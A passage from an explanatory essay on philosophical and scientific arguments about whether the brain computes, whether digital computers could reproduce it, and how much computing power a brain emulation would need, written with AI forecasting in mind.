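They also conclude that cognition involves computation in at least the robust sense, but they leave finding the mapping to empirical research. This makes particular claims about the brain much easier to refute than the general one. Suppose a neuroscientist proposes that the states of a neural computation are the firing rates of certain neurons. If two neurons with the same firing rate later behave differently because their chemistry differs, their physical states carry more information about what happens next than their firing rates do, and the proposal fails. But the neuroscientist can add the chemistry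 to the computation's states and try again. To show that the brain does not compute, someone would have to rule out every such mapping.

Danielle Williams, a philosopher who commented on the book, objects that Anderson and Piccinini use the mechanistic account, not their new one, when they discuss biology. They argue that the rate and timing of spikes are multiply realizable, that a process which manipulates such properties is medium-independent, and that a medium-independent process which follows rules is a computation. Anderson and Piccinini reply that the two accounts are complementary. A robust mapping shows that a system performs a computation, and the mechanistic account adds that performing it is the system's function.

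This reply explains how someone can hold both accounts, but Williams's complaint still matters for the verdict on the brain. Without a mapping for the brain, that verdict depends on the argument about medium independence, and Maley's lock is a counterexample to the definition behind that argument. Kersten admires the book but has related doubts about whether the new account has made the mechanistic one obsolete and how it fits the computational models that neuroscientists use.

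André Curtis-Trudel doubts that we need a general test for computing. He compares describing a system computationally to counting. The same pile of cardboard is one deck and 52 cards, and which count we want depends on what we are trying to find out. He thinks we should judge computational descriptions by how well they serve a scientific purpose. Anderson and Piccinini reply that a count is objective once we have settled how to divide the pile, while an arbitrary grouping of a rock's states captures nothing about how the rock works.

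Curtis-Trudel's approach suits forecasters quite well. They want to know whether engineers can build a machine that does what brains do, and a computational description of the brain serves that purpose if a machine built to fit it works. On this approach, though, perhaps no discovery could show that the brain does not compute. Only particular computational descriptions can be wrong, as "53 cards" is wrong for an ordinary deck.

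### Does a computer have to be programmable?

Richards and Lillicrap argued in 2022 that neuroscientists' version of this dispute is only semantic. Outside computer science, they say, people use "computer" for manufactured devices that process inputs in sequence, which excludes the brain. Computer scientists use the word for physical machinery that could in theory compute any computable function, meaning any function whose values an algorithm can calculate. Richards and Lillicrap think the brain is literally a computer in this second sense. A thrown ball is not, because it could compute only the functions that describe its own flight.

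Richards and Lillicrap give two main arguments that the brain is a computer under this definition. The first is that a person with a pencil, paper and enough time could carry out any computer program. The second is that real neural circuits can probably do whatever artificial neural networks can, and in theory those can compute any computable function. They recommend that scientists who use this definition stop asking whether the brain is a computer and ask what kind of computer it is.

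Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, replies that the words "in theory" hide what is special about computers. Brette defines a computer as something people can program. Someone could in theory assemble a circuit for any computable function from an infinite pile of electronic components, but the pile is not a computer, because it has no machinery for building circuits on instruction. A brain likewise does not assemble its neurons into whatever network someone asks for. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed the brain was a computer in Brette's sense, but he was a dualist who thought the mind programs it. If there is no separate mind, Brette sees nothing that could change the brain's program at will. A cat, for example, can learn but cannot program itself to play chess.

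The example of the pile of components is a good answer to the argument from neural networks, but not to the argument from pencil and paper, because people can follow new instructions. Brette accepts that an educated person can be a computer in this sense, but he doesn't think this shows that all cognition, including a cat's, consists of unconscious steps like those of someone doing multiplication.

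The brain could compute even if Brette is right that nobody can program it. Slide rules and simple pocket calculators compute, and nobody can program those either. Maley makes the same point about analog computers in general. Brette's objection to the claim that the brain runs algorithms is more relevant. An algorithm breaks a task into elementary operations and performs them in a certain order. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations are laws that relate physical quantities, like the laws of planetary motion, rather than an algorithm. Programmers can solve the equations in small numerical steps, but neurons do not go through those steps. Anyone who claims that the brain runs an algorithm therefore has to identify its elementary operations, and Brette thinks that attempts to do this have had limited success.

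In 2022, Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues looked for an alternative to the computer metaphor. If a new framework fully explained thought without the notion of computation, that would be strong evidence against the view that the brain computes. Even then, a digital computer might be able to simulate the brain, as it can simulate planets.

The table shows how much the verdict on the brain depends on the definition.

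| Definition of computing or of a computer | The brain would fail if | Verdict on the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic (Piccinini) | Its signals depended on the particular chemistry of neurons | Computes, but probably not digitally |
| Representational (Maley) | It had no representations, or its mechanisms responded to the wrong properties | Computes, probably as an analog computer |
| Robust mapping (Anderson and Piccinini) | No mapping of its states carried the right amount of information | Computes, but the mapping is still to be found |
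| Universal machine (Richards and Lillicrap) | There were programs it could not carry out even with unlimited time and memory | Is a computer |
| Programmable machine (Brette) | Nothing could change its program at will | Is not a computer |

Richards and Lillicrap's definition gives the most confident "yes" to whether the brain is a computer, but meeting it only implies that the brain can in theory do anything a digital computer can. A forecaster needs to know the converse, whether a digital computer can do anything a brain can. For example, a person can work through a chess program by hand, but that doesn't show that any program could do the person's job.

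### What if the brain is an analog computer?

Piccinini's account is more useful here, because if a process is medium-independent, something other than neurons could in principle carry it out. But he and Anderson conclude only that cognition involves computation, so it may also involve other things. For example, Chirimuuta points out that the brain's changes during learning depend on chemical processes that current neural network models leave out. If the brain computes with its spikes but also depends on its chemistry to learn, it would be true that the brain computes, but a machine that copied only the spikes would not learn as people do.

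Maley thinks the brain is probably an analog computer, while nearly all the computers whose progress forecasters track are digital. A digital computer can approximate an analog computation, but it computes in a different way. Maley's account of computing does not answer how close the approximation has to be or whether any process in the brain is beyond a digital machine, which are questions about the simulation reading. So a forecaster could become certain that the brain computes without learning whether digital hardware can match it, or how much that would cost.

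Chirimuuta uses a person signalling with one arm to explain why analog and digital computing might need different resources. In a digital code that recognises only "up" and "down", the arm conveys one bit. In an analog code, every angle that an observer can distinguish is a separate signal. If observers can tell 16 angles apart, one arm conveys four bits, and a digital signaller would need four arms to match it. However, observers are more likely to misread the analog signal. According to Chirimuuta, Rahul Sarpeshkar showed in 1998 that analog computing can in principle use far less energy and far fewer components than digital computing, although digital computing copes much better with noise. Integration, which means adding up a quantity that keeps changing, is another example. Some analog machines can do it in one basic operation, while a digital computer has to break it into many small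 sums, and each sum into many operations on single digits.

A difference of this kind could change a forecast a great deal. Suppose someone assumes that each operation in the brain takes one digital operation to reproduce, and so expects people to be able to afford enough computing to reproduce them all in 2035. Suppose also that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two years. If each of the brain's operations actually takes ten digital operations, the date is less than seven years later. If each takes a thousand, the date is about 20 years later, in 2055, though the computing reading is equally true in both cases.

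Chirimuuta argues that human-like artificial general intelligence on digital hardware is not feasible, though she does not claim that the brain is an analog computer and takes no position on whether it computes at all. She calls a system practically medium-independent if some formal description accounts for all its known capacities and people could feasibly implement that description in a fundamentally different material. She argues that no description of the brain meets both conditions, because one without the chemistry would miss some of the brain's capacities, and adding the chemistry would make it take too much computing to run.

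If she is right, emulating a brain on digital hardware is a much worse fallback than Gloor supposed. But her conclusion has only a limited effect on a timeline for human-level AI. By "human-like" she means a system that has all of a person's capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's algorithms. Human-level AI does not have to meet either condition, and she allows that artificial neural networks may already have an "alien" kind of intelligence. She also does not estimate how much energy a simulation that included the chemistry would need, and leaves open whether it would be more than current technology can supply or more than any technology ever could. The first obstacle would delay emulation, while the second would rule it out on digital machines. Neither would give a forecaster much reason to change the odds that machines reach the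 human level by some other route.

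## Could the brain do something that a digital computer cannot reproduce?

Chirimuuta objects to emulation largely because of the resources it would require. Other critics make the stronger claim that human intelligence depends on something no digital computer could reproduce, even with unlimited time and memory. If they are right, the simulation reading is false, however cheap computing becomes. Their opponents often cite the Church–Turing thesis, but in its original form the thesis does not settle the question.

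### Clerks and neurons

In 1936, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward their thesis, a computer was a person who did calculations by rote. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can do any calculation that such a person could, given enough time and paper. In *The Church-Turing Thesis* (2019), the philosophers Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir explain that Turing's main argument for it appeals to human limits, such as how many symbols a person can take in at a glance. Because these limits apply to a person doing calculations, we can't infer from them what the person's neurons can do.

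Many writers have still used the mathematical Church–Turing thesis to argue that a computer could do whatever the mind does. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, calls this mistake the Church–Turing fallacy, following Copeland. One of his examples comes from Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote in 1990 that a digital computer with the right program and enough memory and time can compute any "rule-governed input–output function".

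A function can follow a definite rule even though no Turing machine can compute it. The halting function, for example, takes a program and some data, and outputs 1 if the program eventually stops on that data and 0 if it runs forever. Every program either stops or doesn't, so there is always a right answer, but Turing's results imply that no Turing machine gives it in every case. So even if the brain obeys definite laws, a Turing machine might be unable to compute what it does. The Church-Turing thesis would rule this out only if we already knew that the brain works through a procedure a clerk could follow.

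### The modest and bold theses

A forecaster needs a thesis about physics. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, separates a modest version from a bold one, and Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, word them roughly as follows:

- **Modest:** A Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes.
- **Bold:** A universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy.

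The modest thesis supports the simulation reading only if the brain computes and its computations account for its intelligent behaviour. The bold thesis supports that reading without either premise, because it applies to brains whether or not they compute.

Piccinini thinks the bold thesis would give the computational theory of mind only a "Pyrrhic victory". Psychologists turned to computation to explain what is special about minds, and a thesis that applies equally to every physical object can't do that. But a forecaster only wants to know whether a computer could do what a brain does, and would learn a great deal if someone established the bold thesis.

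The main threat to the modest thesis is a hypercomputer, a machine that computes something no Turing machine can. The mathematician Istvan Németi and his colleagues have designed one in some detail. An ordinary computer stays on Earth and runs a program while an observer travels towards a rotating black hole. Gravity slows the observer's clock without limit relative to clocks on Earth, so the computer can run forever during what the observer experiences as an hour. The computer sends a signal if the program stops. An observer who has heard nothing after an hour knows that the program never stops, and so has a value of the halting function.

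Physicists dispute whether the observer could survive receiving the signal, and the computer might need infinite memory. Piccinini argues that a process counts as computing only if a finite observer could use it to get the answers they want, and that nobody has shown that any proposed hypercomputer meets this condition. *Hypercomputation and the Physical Church‐Turing Thesis* (2003), a review of five approaches, also finds it implausible that anyone could build one. Piccinini sees little reason to think that neurons have access to exotic resources such as black holes, so the modest thesis is fairly safe for brains.

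The bold thesis is harder to assess. The Brains Blog post *The Unexplained Intellect* argues for it on the grounds that the laws governing how the world changes over time are probably mathematically well behaved, so a Turing machine can approximate them. Copeland and Shagrir agree that the known laws mostly give computable results, but they discuss an exception. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found that the wave equation can turn a computable starting condition into an uncomputable outcome. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that such a complicated starting condition is unlikely to arise naturally, and that physics is never accurate to more than a few decimal digits.

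True randomness is a more realistic problem. Church showed in 1940 that no Turing machine can produce an infinite random sequence. If atoms decay at random and could go on doing so forever, the bold thesis is strictly false. But this would not matter to a forecaster, because no human ability depends on one particular sequence of coin tosses. A simulation only needs random numbers with the right statistics. If program-generated numbers were not good enough, an engineer could connect the computer to a Geiger counter.

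Copeland and Shagrir wrote in 2019 that there was "not a shred of evidence" against even a stronger thesis than the bold one, but that it would be premature to assert it. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including several Google DeepMind researchers, take a similar position on the brain in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess whether AI systems are conscious. They call it an open question whether a Turing machine could compute the brain's dynamics, and a further question whether people could build hardware able to run the simulation. According to them, the mainstream view is that the brain is a classical system that standard numerical methods could in principle simulate.

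Even if the question is open, the two answers need not be equally likely. A forecaster's confidence should depend on the strength of the particular arguments against the mainstream view.

### Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments comes from logic. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove every truth it can express. For each such system, he showed how to construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". A consistent system cannot prove its own G, so G is true.

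Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues that every machine is a concrete version of some formal system. Any consistent machine that can do arithmetic therefore has a sentence it can't produce as true, although we can see that it is true. He concludes that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind.

The argument fails at the claim that we can see that G is true. Gödel's proof establishes that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove this conditional itself. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. This may be easy for basic arithmetic, but a program that matched a mathematician would be enormous, and nobody could tell by looking at it that it would never contradict itself. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. Experts also misjudge much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern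 logic, spent years on a set of axioms that Bertrand Russell showed to be contradictory in 1902. And if human mathematicians are sometimes inconsistent, a machine that matched them could be inconsistent too, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to it.

*Provability of Consistency*, a 2026 preprint, raises another objection to Lucas. It claims that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a sense that the mathematician David Hilbert had in mind, and that machines can therefore recognize their own consistency. But it accepts that a machine still can't prove the standard formal sentence that expresses its consistency. Lucas could restate his argument in terms of that sentence, so Putnam's objection is the better reply.

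If Lucas was right after all, it would be impossible even in principle to build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. But human-level AI only has to match an average person, and the average person has never tried to judge a Gödel sentence. A machine that could not assert one could still write contracts and diagnose illnesses. Lucas's conclusion would matter to a forecaster mainly because it would suggest that brains use some process computers lack, which might also contribute to ordinary thinking.

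### Penrose and quantum physics

The physicist Roger Penrose starts from the same theorem but also proposes such a process. He thinks mathematical insight depends on undiscovered physics, in which quantum states collapse in a way that no Turing machine can compute. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons.

The main objection to quantum theories of the brain, as Chandaria and colleagues report, is that quantum states there don't last long enough to play a role in neural processes. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that these states last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the relevant neural processes take at least a thousandth of a second, ten billion times longer. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed the calculation in 2002. More recently, researchers have claimed experimental evidence of quantum effects in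 microtubules at room temperature, though other scientists contest this.

Even if those experiments are right, they do not show that the brain does anything uncomputable. Standard quantum mechanics is computable, though hard to simulate. A classical computer may need 2ⁿ numbers to describe n interacting particles with two states each, which is about a thousand for 10 particles and about 10¹⁵ for 50. If thinking depended on large quantum states of this kind, ordinary chips could not feasibly simulate it, but a quantum computer might. Penrose's conclusion requires new, uncomputable physics and a brain that uses it. The Gödel argument is his main reason to expect either, so his theory has little support if that argument fails.

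### Bringsjord and Chalmers

In his commentary on Chalmers's article, the logician Selmer Bringsjord claimed that people exceed Turing machines and that AI cannot. His main argument was that systems at the Turing level can never create systems above it, and he concluded that ordinary AI could not lead to machines far more intelligent than people.

Chalmers gave four replies. First, a system's intelligence does not depend on which class of functions it can compute. If people are at the Turing level, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of the range of intelligence at that level. Second, the theory of computation limits only what a machine can create from its internal resources and its digital inputs and outputs. A Turing-level machine that could manipulate uncomputable processes in nature might use them to build a super-Turing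 device, as a person might. Third, Bringsjord's commentary gives no argument that people exceed Turing machines, and Chalmers thinks the Gödelian arguments Bringsjord uses elsewhere fail. Fourth, if people did exceed Turing machines, AI could do so by the same natural means.

The first reply is the most useful to a forecaster. A device that could only solve the halting problem would do something no Turing machine can, but it could not do ordinary tasks. Conversely, a digital computer might do every paid job better than people even if some people could do one uncomputable thing. For his argument to affect a forecast, Bringsjord would have to show that people need the uncomputable part of their thought for ordinary tasks.

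### Infinite precision and noise

Another argument does not depend on new physics. Chandaria and colleagues cite Hava Siegelmann, a computer scientist who showed that certain analog neural networks can compute functions that no Turing machine can. The connection strengths in these networks are real numbers with infinitely many digits, and those digits can store answers. For example, the nth digit of one connection's strength could be 1 if the nth program on some list halts and 0 if it doesn't. A network that could read any digit would then solve the halting problem. If the brain uses continuous quantities in this way, a digital computer would lose something essential by rounding them off.

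Noise makes this very unlikely. Suppose the voltage in a neuron varies over a range of 100 millivolts and random disturbances shift it by about 1 millivolt. The signal is then 100 times larger than its noise, and anything that responds to the voltage can distinguish only about 100 levels. Picking out one of 100 levels takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, which uses the square of the ratio, gives the same answer for each sample, meaning each separate reading of the signal:

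½ × log₂(1 + 100²) ≈ 6.6 bits

A computer that stores each reading in 7 bits can distinguish 128 levels, which is slightly finer than the noise. The standard 32-bit format for decimal numbers has 24 bits of precision, enough for more than 16 million levels. Its rounding errors would be negligible compared with the disturbances that the neuron already tolerates.

The brain could recover a few of the hidden digits by averaging many noisy readings, but not the unlimited number that Siegelmann's networks need. Each extra decimal digit requires noise ten times smaller, which takes 100 times as many independent readings. A neuron that took a thousand readings a second for 80 years would collect about 2.5 trillion, enough for about six extra digits, and the connection strength would have to stay exactly the same the whole time.

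So a digital computer doesn't need infinite precision to match a noisy brain. This result covers only how precisely a simulation must track each quantity, not how many quantities it must include, and that number determines most of the computation required.

### Chaos

Tiny rounding errors can grow in a chaotic system. Pitowsky discusses a particle that bounces between mirrors so that any error in the estimate of its position doubles every round. To predict the position to within ½ after k rounds, we have to measure the starting position to within 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. A measurement accurate to one part in a million is enough to do this for about 19 rounds. Making it a thousand times more accurate adds only about ten rounds.

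Suppose errors in some part of the brain double every hundredth of a second. A disturbance of 1% would then grow as large as the signal in less than a tenth of a second. Even with the best possible scan, no computer could predict in detail for long what such a brain would do. This kind of error growth is one of Piccinini's reasons for saying, in the 2007 paper, that on any demanding standard it is "far from true" that computers can approximate every physical system.

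The right standard for a simulation depends on its purpose, as Piccinini also says. Chaos rules out predicting one person's exact words next Tuesday, but a simulation meant to match the person's abilities only has to do as well as the brain would, and noise sends the brain itself down a different path each time. A chess master who hears a cough in the audience may play a different game as a result, but will not start playing like a beginner. If human abilities depended on the details that chaos amplifies, a disturbance as small as a passing lorry could destroy them. They must instead depend on features that stay much the same whichever path the brain takes, and a simulation could share those features without following any particular path.

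*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to digital consciousness, includes the point that engineers design digital computers to suppress chaotic effects. This is true of the transistors, but a program running on predictable chips can still simulate a chaotic system, as weather programs do every day.

Chaos therefore rules out predicting a brain exactly, but not necessarily reproducing its abilities. This argument assumes, however, that the simulation's equations are roughly right. If they are wrong, the simulation may perform poorly on every path it takes.

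### Landgrebe and Smith on missing models

Landgrebe and Smith argued in their book that no mathematics can adequately model the brain, which seemed to deny that a computer could simulate it even in principle. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, are more careful. They write that they do not consider a complex system's dynamics uncomputable once somebody knows them. But they claim that nobody can obtain the equations or measure the starting conditions, which for a brain would mean the quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. Strictly speaking, a computer could still simulate the brain in principle. But a program that nobody can ever find would be useless, so if they are right, a forecaster should still put most of the probability on "never".

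Their second argument, about learning, addresses engineers who hope to train a system without first understanding the brain. It relies on non-ergodic processes, in which what happens to one individual over time differs from the average over many individuals. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, so players who start with $100 have about $13,000 on average after 100 rounds. But a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has only about 50 cents, because a win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.9.

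Landgrebe and Smith say that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic in a much more complicated way. A machine learning system's good results in training guarantee good results later only if the situations it encounters come from the same distribution as its training data, which never happens in a world that keeps changing.

But people have no such guarantee either. They also learn from a past that differs from the future, and they often cope. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that people cope by a method that no program could contain. The fact that the theorem does not apply shows only that success isn't certain. Landgrebe and Smith also object that an exact simulation of one brain would follow one path through an unpredictable world and could not forecast it. But a real brain does no more than that. An exact simulation that responded to its surroundings as a person would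 is a human-level AI.

Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith get from a claim about brains to a claim about AI by assuming that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a behaviour, which is producing the same outputs for the same inputs by any method, from emulating it, which is doing it in the same way, perhaps with the same algorithm. For example, a machine that multiplies by repeated addition simulates one that does long multiplication, but doesn't emulate it. Many AI researchers want only to simulate human abilities. So even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody will ever emulate a brain, engineers could still build human-level AI.

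Rapaport's complaint that they demand perfection also applies to their view that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and Rapaport suggests asking instead whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith added that the high scores of large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text) are poor evidence of general ability. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, and signs that models had seen some solutions during training. Prior exposure inflates scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which lowers them. Landgrebe and Smith also concede in a footnote that language models are "very effective and efficient" at software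 engineering if people carefully review their output. Developers built these systems without a complete model of a programmer's brain. This shows that partial models can achieve a lot in a demanding profession, though it doesn't prove that they can reach the human level everywhere.

### Rules and relevance

From the 1960s onwards, Hubert Dreyfus objected to the idea that the mind works by following rules, and argued that skilled people do not do so even unconsciously. A learner may change gear at a speed the instructor has named, but an experienced driver changes gear when the engine sounds and feels right. Dreyfus thought that this sense of the situation comes from having a body and a way of life, and that no list of facts and rules could replace it.

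This was a powerful criticism of the AI research of his time, in which programmers tried to write down such lists. It is much weaker against artificial neural networks, which learn from examples. A network follows rules of arithmetic at every step, but it need not contain any rule about when to change gear. Dreyfus's argument could therefore be correct about human skill and still give no reason to doubt that digital computers can acquire it.

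In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), the biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argue that there is a more basic difficulty than finding rules for particular skills. An algorithm can solve a problem only after someone has defined it by specifying the possible inputs and moves. An organism could attend to indefinitely many things, and must first work out which of them matter. For an algorithm to do this, something would already have had to define the problem of working out what matters, which itself requires judging what matters, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues think organisms avoid this regress because they constantly rebuild and maintain themselves, so some things are good or bad for them in a way that nothing is for a program. They conclude that an organism's agency is not computational.

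An organism's way of picking out what matters may not itself be an algorithm. But computers can simulate processes that are not algorithms, such as the motion of planets. If a physical process in the organism ends the regress, a simulation of that process could produce the same choices, unless the process is uncomputable for some further reason. A machine could also get its sense of relevance from its designers and its training, much as an animal inherits some of its own from evolution. The machine might not care about anything, but a forecaster only needs to know whether it would attend to the right things. So this argument would lower the odds of human-level AI only if we also assume that a system with nothing at stake will keep missing what matters.

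### Which arguments would change a forecast?

The table assumes, for each argument, that its conclusion is true. "Lowers it" refers to the probability that human-level AI will ever exist.

| Argument | What would follow | Effect on a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas | No consistent program can match human mathematical insight | Lowers it slightly, unless the same insight is needed elsewhere |
| Penrose, Bringsjord | Human thought uses uncomputable processes | Lowers it if ordinary tasks need them; new hardware might still work |
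| Siegelmann's networks, applied to brains | Thought depends on infinitely precise quantities | Lowers it for digital machines; analog ones might still work |
| Chaos | Nobody can predict a particular brain for long | No effect; rules out an exact copy of a person's future behaviour |
| Landgrebe and Smith on brains | Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a brain | Rules out emulation only |
| Landgrebe and Smith on learning | No trained system can cope with an open world | Lowers it a great deal |
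| Dreyfus | Nobody can write human skill down as rules | Rules out hand-written rules only |
| Jaeger and colleagues | Picking out what matters is not computation | Lowers it only if machines without needs perform worse |

Landgrebe and Smith's argument about learning would change a forecast the most, because it covers every method that engineers now use and doesn't depend on strange physics. It is also the easiest to test, since it implies that trained systems will keep failing in situations that differ from their training. Jaeger's argument, with the extra premise, implies that they will keep failing when nobody has defined the problem for them. Each time a machine succeeds at either kind of task under fair conditions, a forecaster has some reason to think these arguments are less likely to be sound. Repeated failures by otherwise capable machines would be a reason to think they are more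 likely to be sound.

Penrose's theory is harder to test in this way because he doesn't list ordinary jobs that require uncomputable physics, so a forecaster can't tell which failures to expect. Physicists could still make the theory more credible by finding an uncomputable process anywhere in nature, and biologists could do so by showing that neurons use it. Until one of these happens, the simulation reading is unproved but probably true, and most of the remaining uncertainty about emulation is about how much of the brain a simulation would have to include.

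## How much of the brain would a simulation have to copy, and at what cost?

Whether anyone could afford to simulate a brain depends on how much of it the simulation has to copy. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates that storing a brain as 100,000 connected regions would take about 30 megabytes of memory, and storing it as separate molecules would take about 3 × 10²⁶ bytes. A phone could hold the first simulation, but nobody could build a computer for the second. So we can't estimate the cost of simulating a brain from the claim that a computer could do it, unless we also know which physical details the simulation may leave out.

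Forecasters usually use FLOP/s to measure how much computing power a simulation needs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

### Layers in a chip and layers in a brain

In a digital computer, engineers decide which physical details matter. Schulman describes four layers in a post for The New Atlantis. The first is a program, such as a web browser. The second is the instructions that make up the program, which come from a fixed set, such as "add these two numbers". The third is the processor that runs them. The fourth is the physical properties of the processor that make no difference to how it carries out the instructions, such as its colour.

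Anyone copying a chip can look up which properties its designers relied on. Nobody designed the brain, so neuroscientists have to discover whether it also has distinct layers, such as program and hardware, and where they lie. Schulman thinks they would have to identify the mind's program, the instructions it uses, the physical unit that carries them out, and which of that unit's properties a simulation can omit. How much can be omitted largely determines how much computation the simulation needs.

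Schulman was responding to news reports that an IBM team had simulated a brain on the scale of a cat's. The team seemed to treat the neuron as the basic unit, simulate only its electrical activity and omit everything smaller, without defending these choices. He points out that the team could have simplified its neurons further, simulated more of them on the same machine, and called the result "human-scale".

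An outsider who models a system at the wrong level of detail can badly misjudge how much computation is needed to copy it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of the V100, a chip that AI developers used widely at the time. It has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s the chip performs. An estimate can also be too low if a model at the chosen level would not work.

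Better access to the brain might not be enough to find the right layer. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not explain how the chip processes information.

### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation depends on scale separation, meaning that large or slow processes are not sensitive to the details of small or fast ones. A computer has scale separation because its logic does not depend on the exact currents in its wires. Turbulent water lacks it, so predicting the water's large movements requires simulating the small ones. If the brain has no scale separation at any level above its atoms, copying it would be hopeless in practice.

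The table lists the 11 levels of detail at which they consider simulating a brain, from coarsest to finest. Each level from 4 to 10 adds detail to the one before it. The last column gives the cost of enough V100 chips to supply the FLOP/s, at Carlsmith's rough 2020 price of $10,000 each. It leaves out the cost of memory, electricity and connecting the chips.

| Level | What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s | Chips at 2020 prices |
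|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing | No estimate | |
| 2. Brain regions | Regions and their connections | No estimate | |
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | $100,000 |
| 4. Spiking network | Spikes of each neuron, state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | $100 million |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels within neurons | 10²² | $1 trillion |
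| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | $10¹⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | $10¹⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of groups of proteins | 10²⁷ | $10¹⁷ |
| 9. Their distribution | Where in the cell the groups are | 10³⁰ | $10²⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | The random movements of each molecule | 10⁴³ | $10³³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions | No estimate | |

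Each estimate multiplies the number of things the simulation tracks by the operations each one needs per time-step and the number of time-steps per second. Level 3, for example, has 10¹³ connections, each needing one operation per time-step, and runs 100 time-steps per second, which gives 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Two of the figures don't match their inputs. At level 4, 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps a second give 10¹⁹, which is ten times the published figure, as Carlsmith also noticed. At level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom divide neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments and allow 1,000 operations per millisecond for each, which gives 10²¹. They reach 10²² only by counting the 1,000 operations at every step, with ten steps per millisecond. The other six figures match their inputs. Even with the corrected figures, a level 5 simulation needs 100 times as much computation as a level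 4 one.

Estimates of the computing power needed can also vary widely for the same level of detail. In 2018 the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that a real-time molecular simulation of the brain would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for single molecules is 25 trillion times larger.

Their estimates came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where they also polled participants on how much detail an emulation would need. The consensus was somewhere from level 4 to level 6, and the estimated computing power differs by a factor of ten million across that range. Two participants thought less detail might be enough, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. People who attend such a workshop are probably more optimistic about brain emulation than most neuroscientists, so the poll is weak evidence that level 6 is detailed enough.

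Simulating the deeper levels may take less computing power than the table shows, because its figures are based on at least 10,000 steps a second for slow processes as well as fast ones. Gene activity changes over minutes or hours, so a simulation could update it far less often than a voltage. Sandberg and Bostrom also report that about 200 chemicals help to change the strength of synapses, but that many of them may perform the same few basic functions. So even if Chirimuuta is right that the brain's chemistry contributes to its abilities, a simulation might be able to summarise the chemistry without tracking every substance.

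### The synapse calculation

A cheaper estimate counts only what happens at synapses, the junctions where a spike in one neuron affects another. Suppose the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each receives one spike a second on average, and a computer needs 10 FLOP to work out the effect of a spike:

10¹⁴ synapses × 1 spike per second × 10 FLOP per spike = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

The next table changes one input at a time, then several together.

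| Change | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| None | 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁵ synapses | 10¹⁶ |
| One spike every ten seconds | 10¹⁴ |
| Ten spikes a second | 10¹⁶ |
| 1 FLOP per spike | 10¹⁴ |
| 100 FLOP per spike | 10¹⁶ |
| 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike every ten seconds, 1 FLOP per spike | 10¹³ |
| 10¹⁵ synapses, one spike a second, 100 FLOP per spike | 10¹⁷ |
| 10 FLOP per synapse every millisecond, spike or no spike | 10¹⁸ |

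The rows for 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ use the low and high ends of Carlsmith's inputs. Most of the synapse counts he found fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. He bases the spike rate mainly on the brain's energy supply. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Several older estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second, which is very hard to reconcile with Lennie's calculation.

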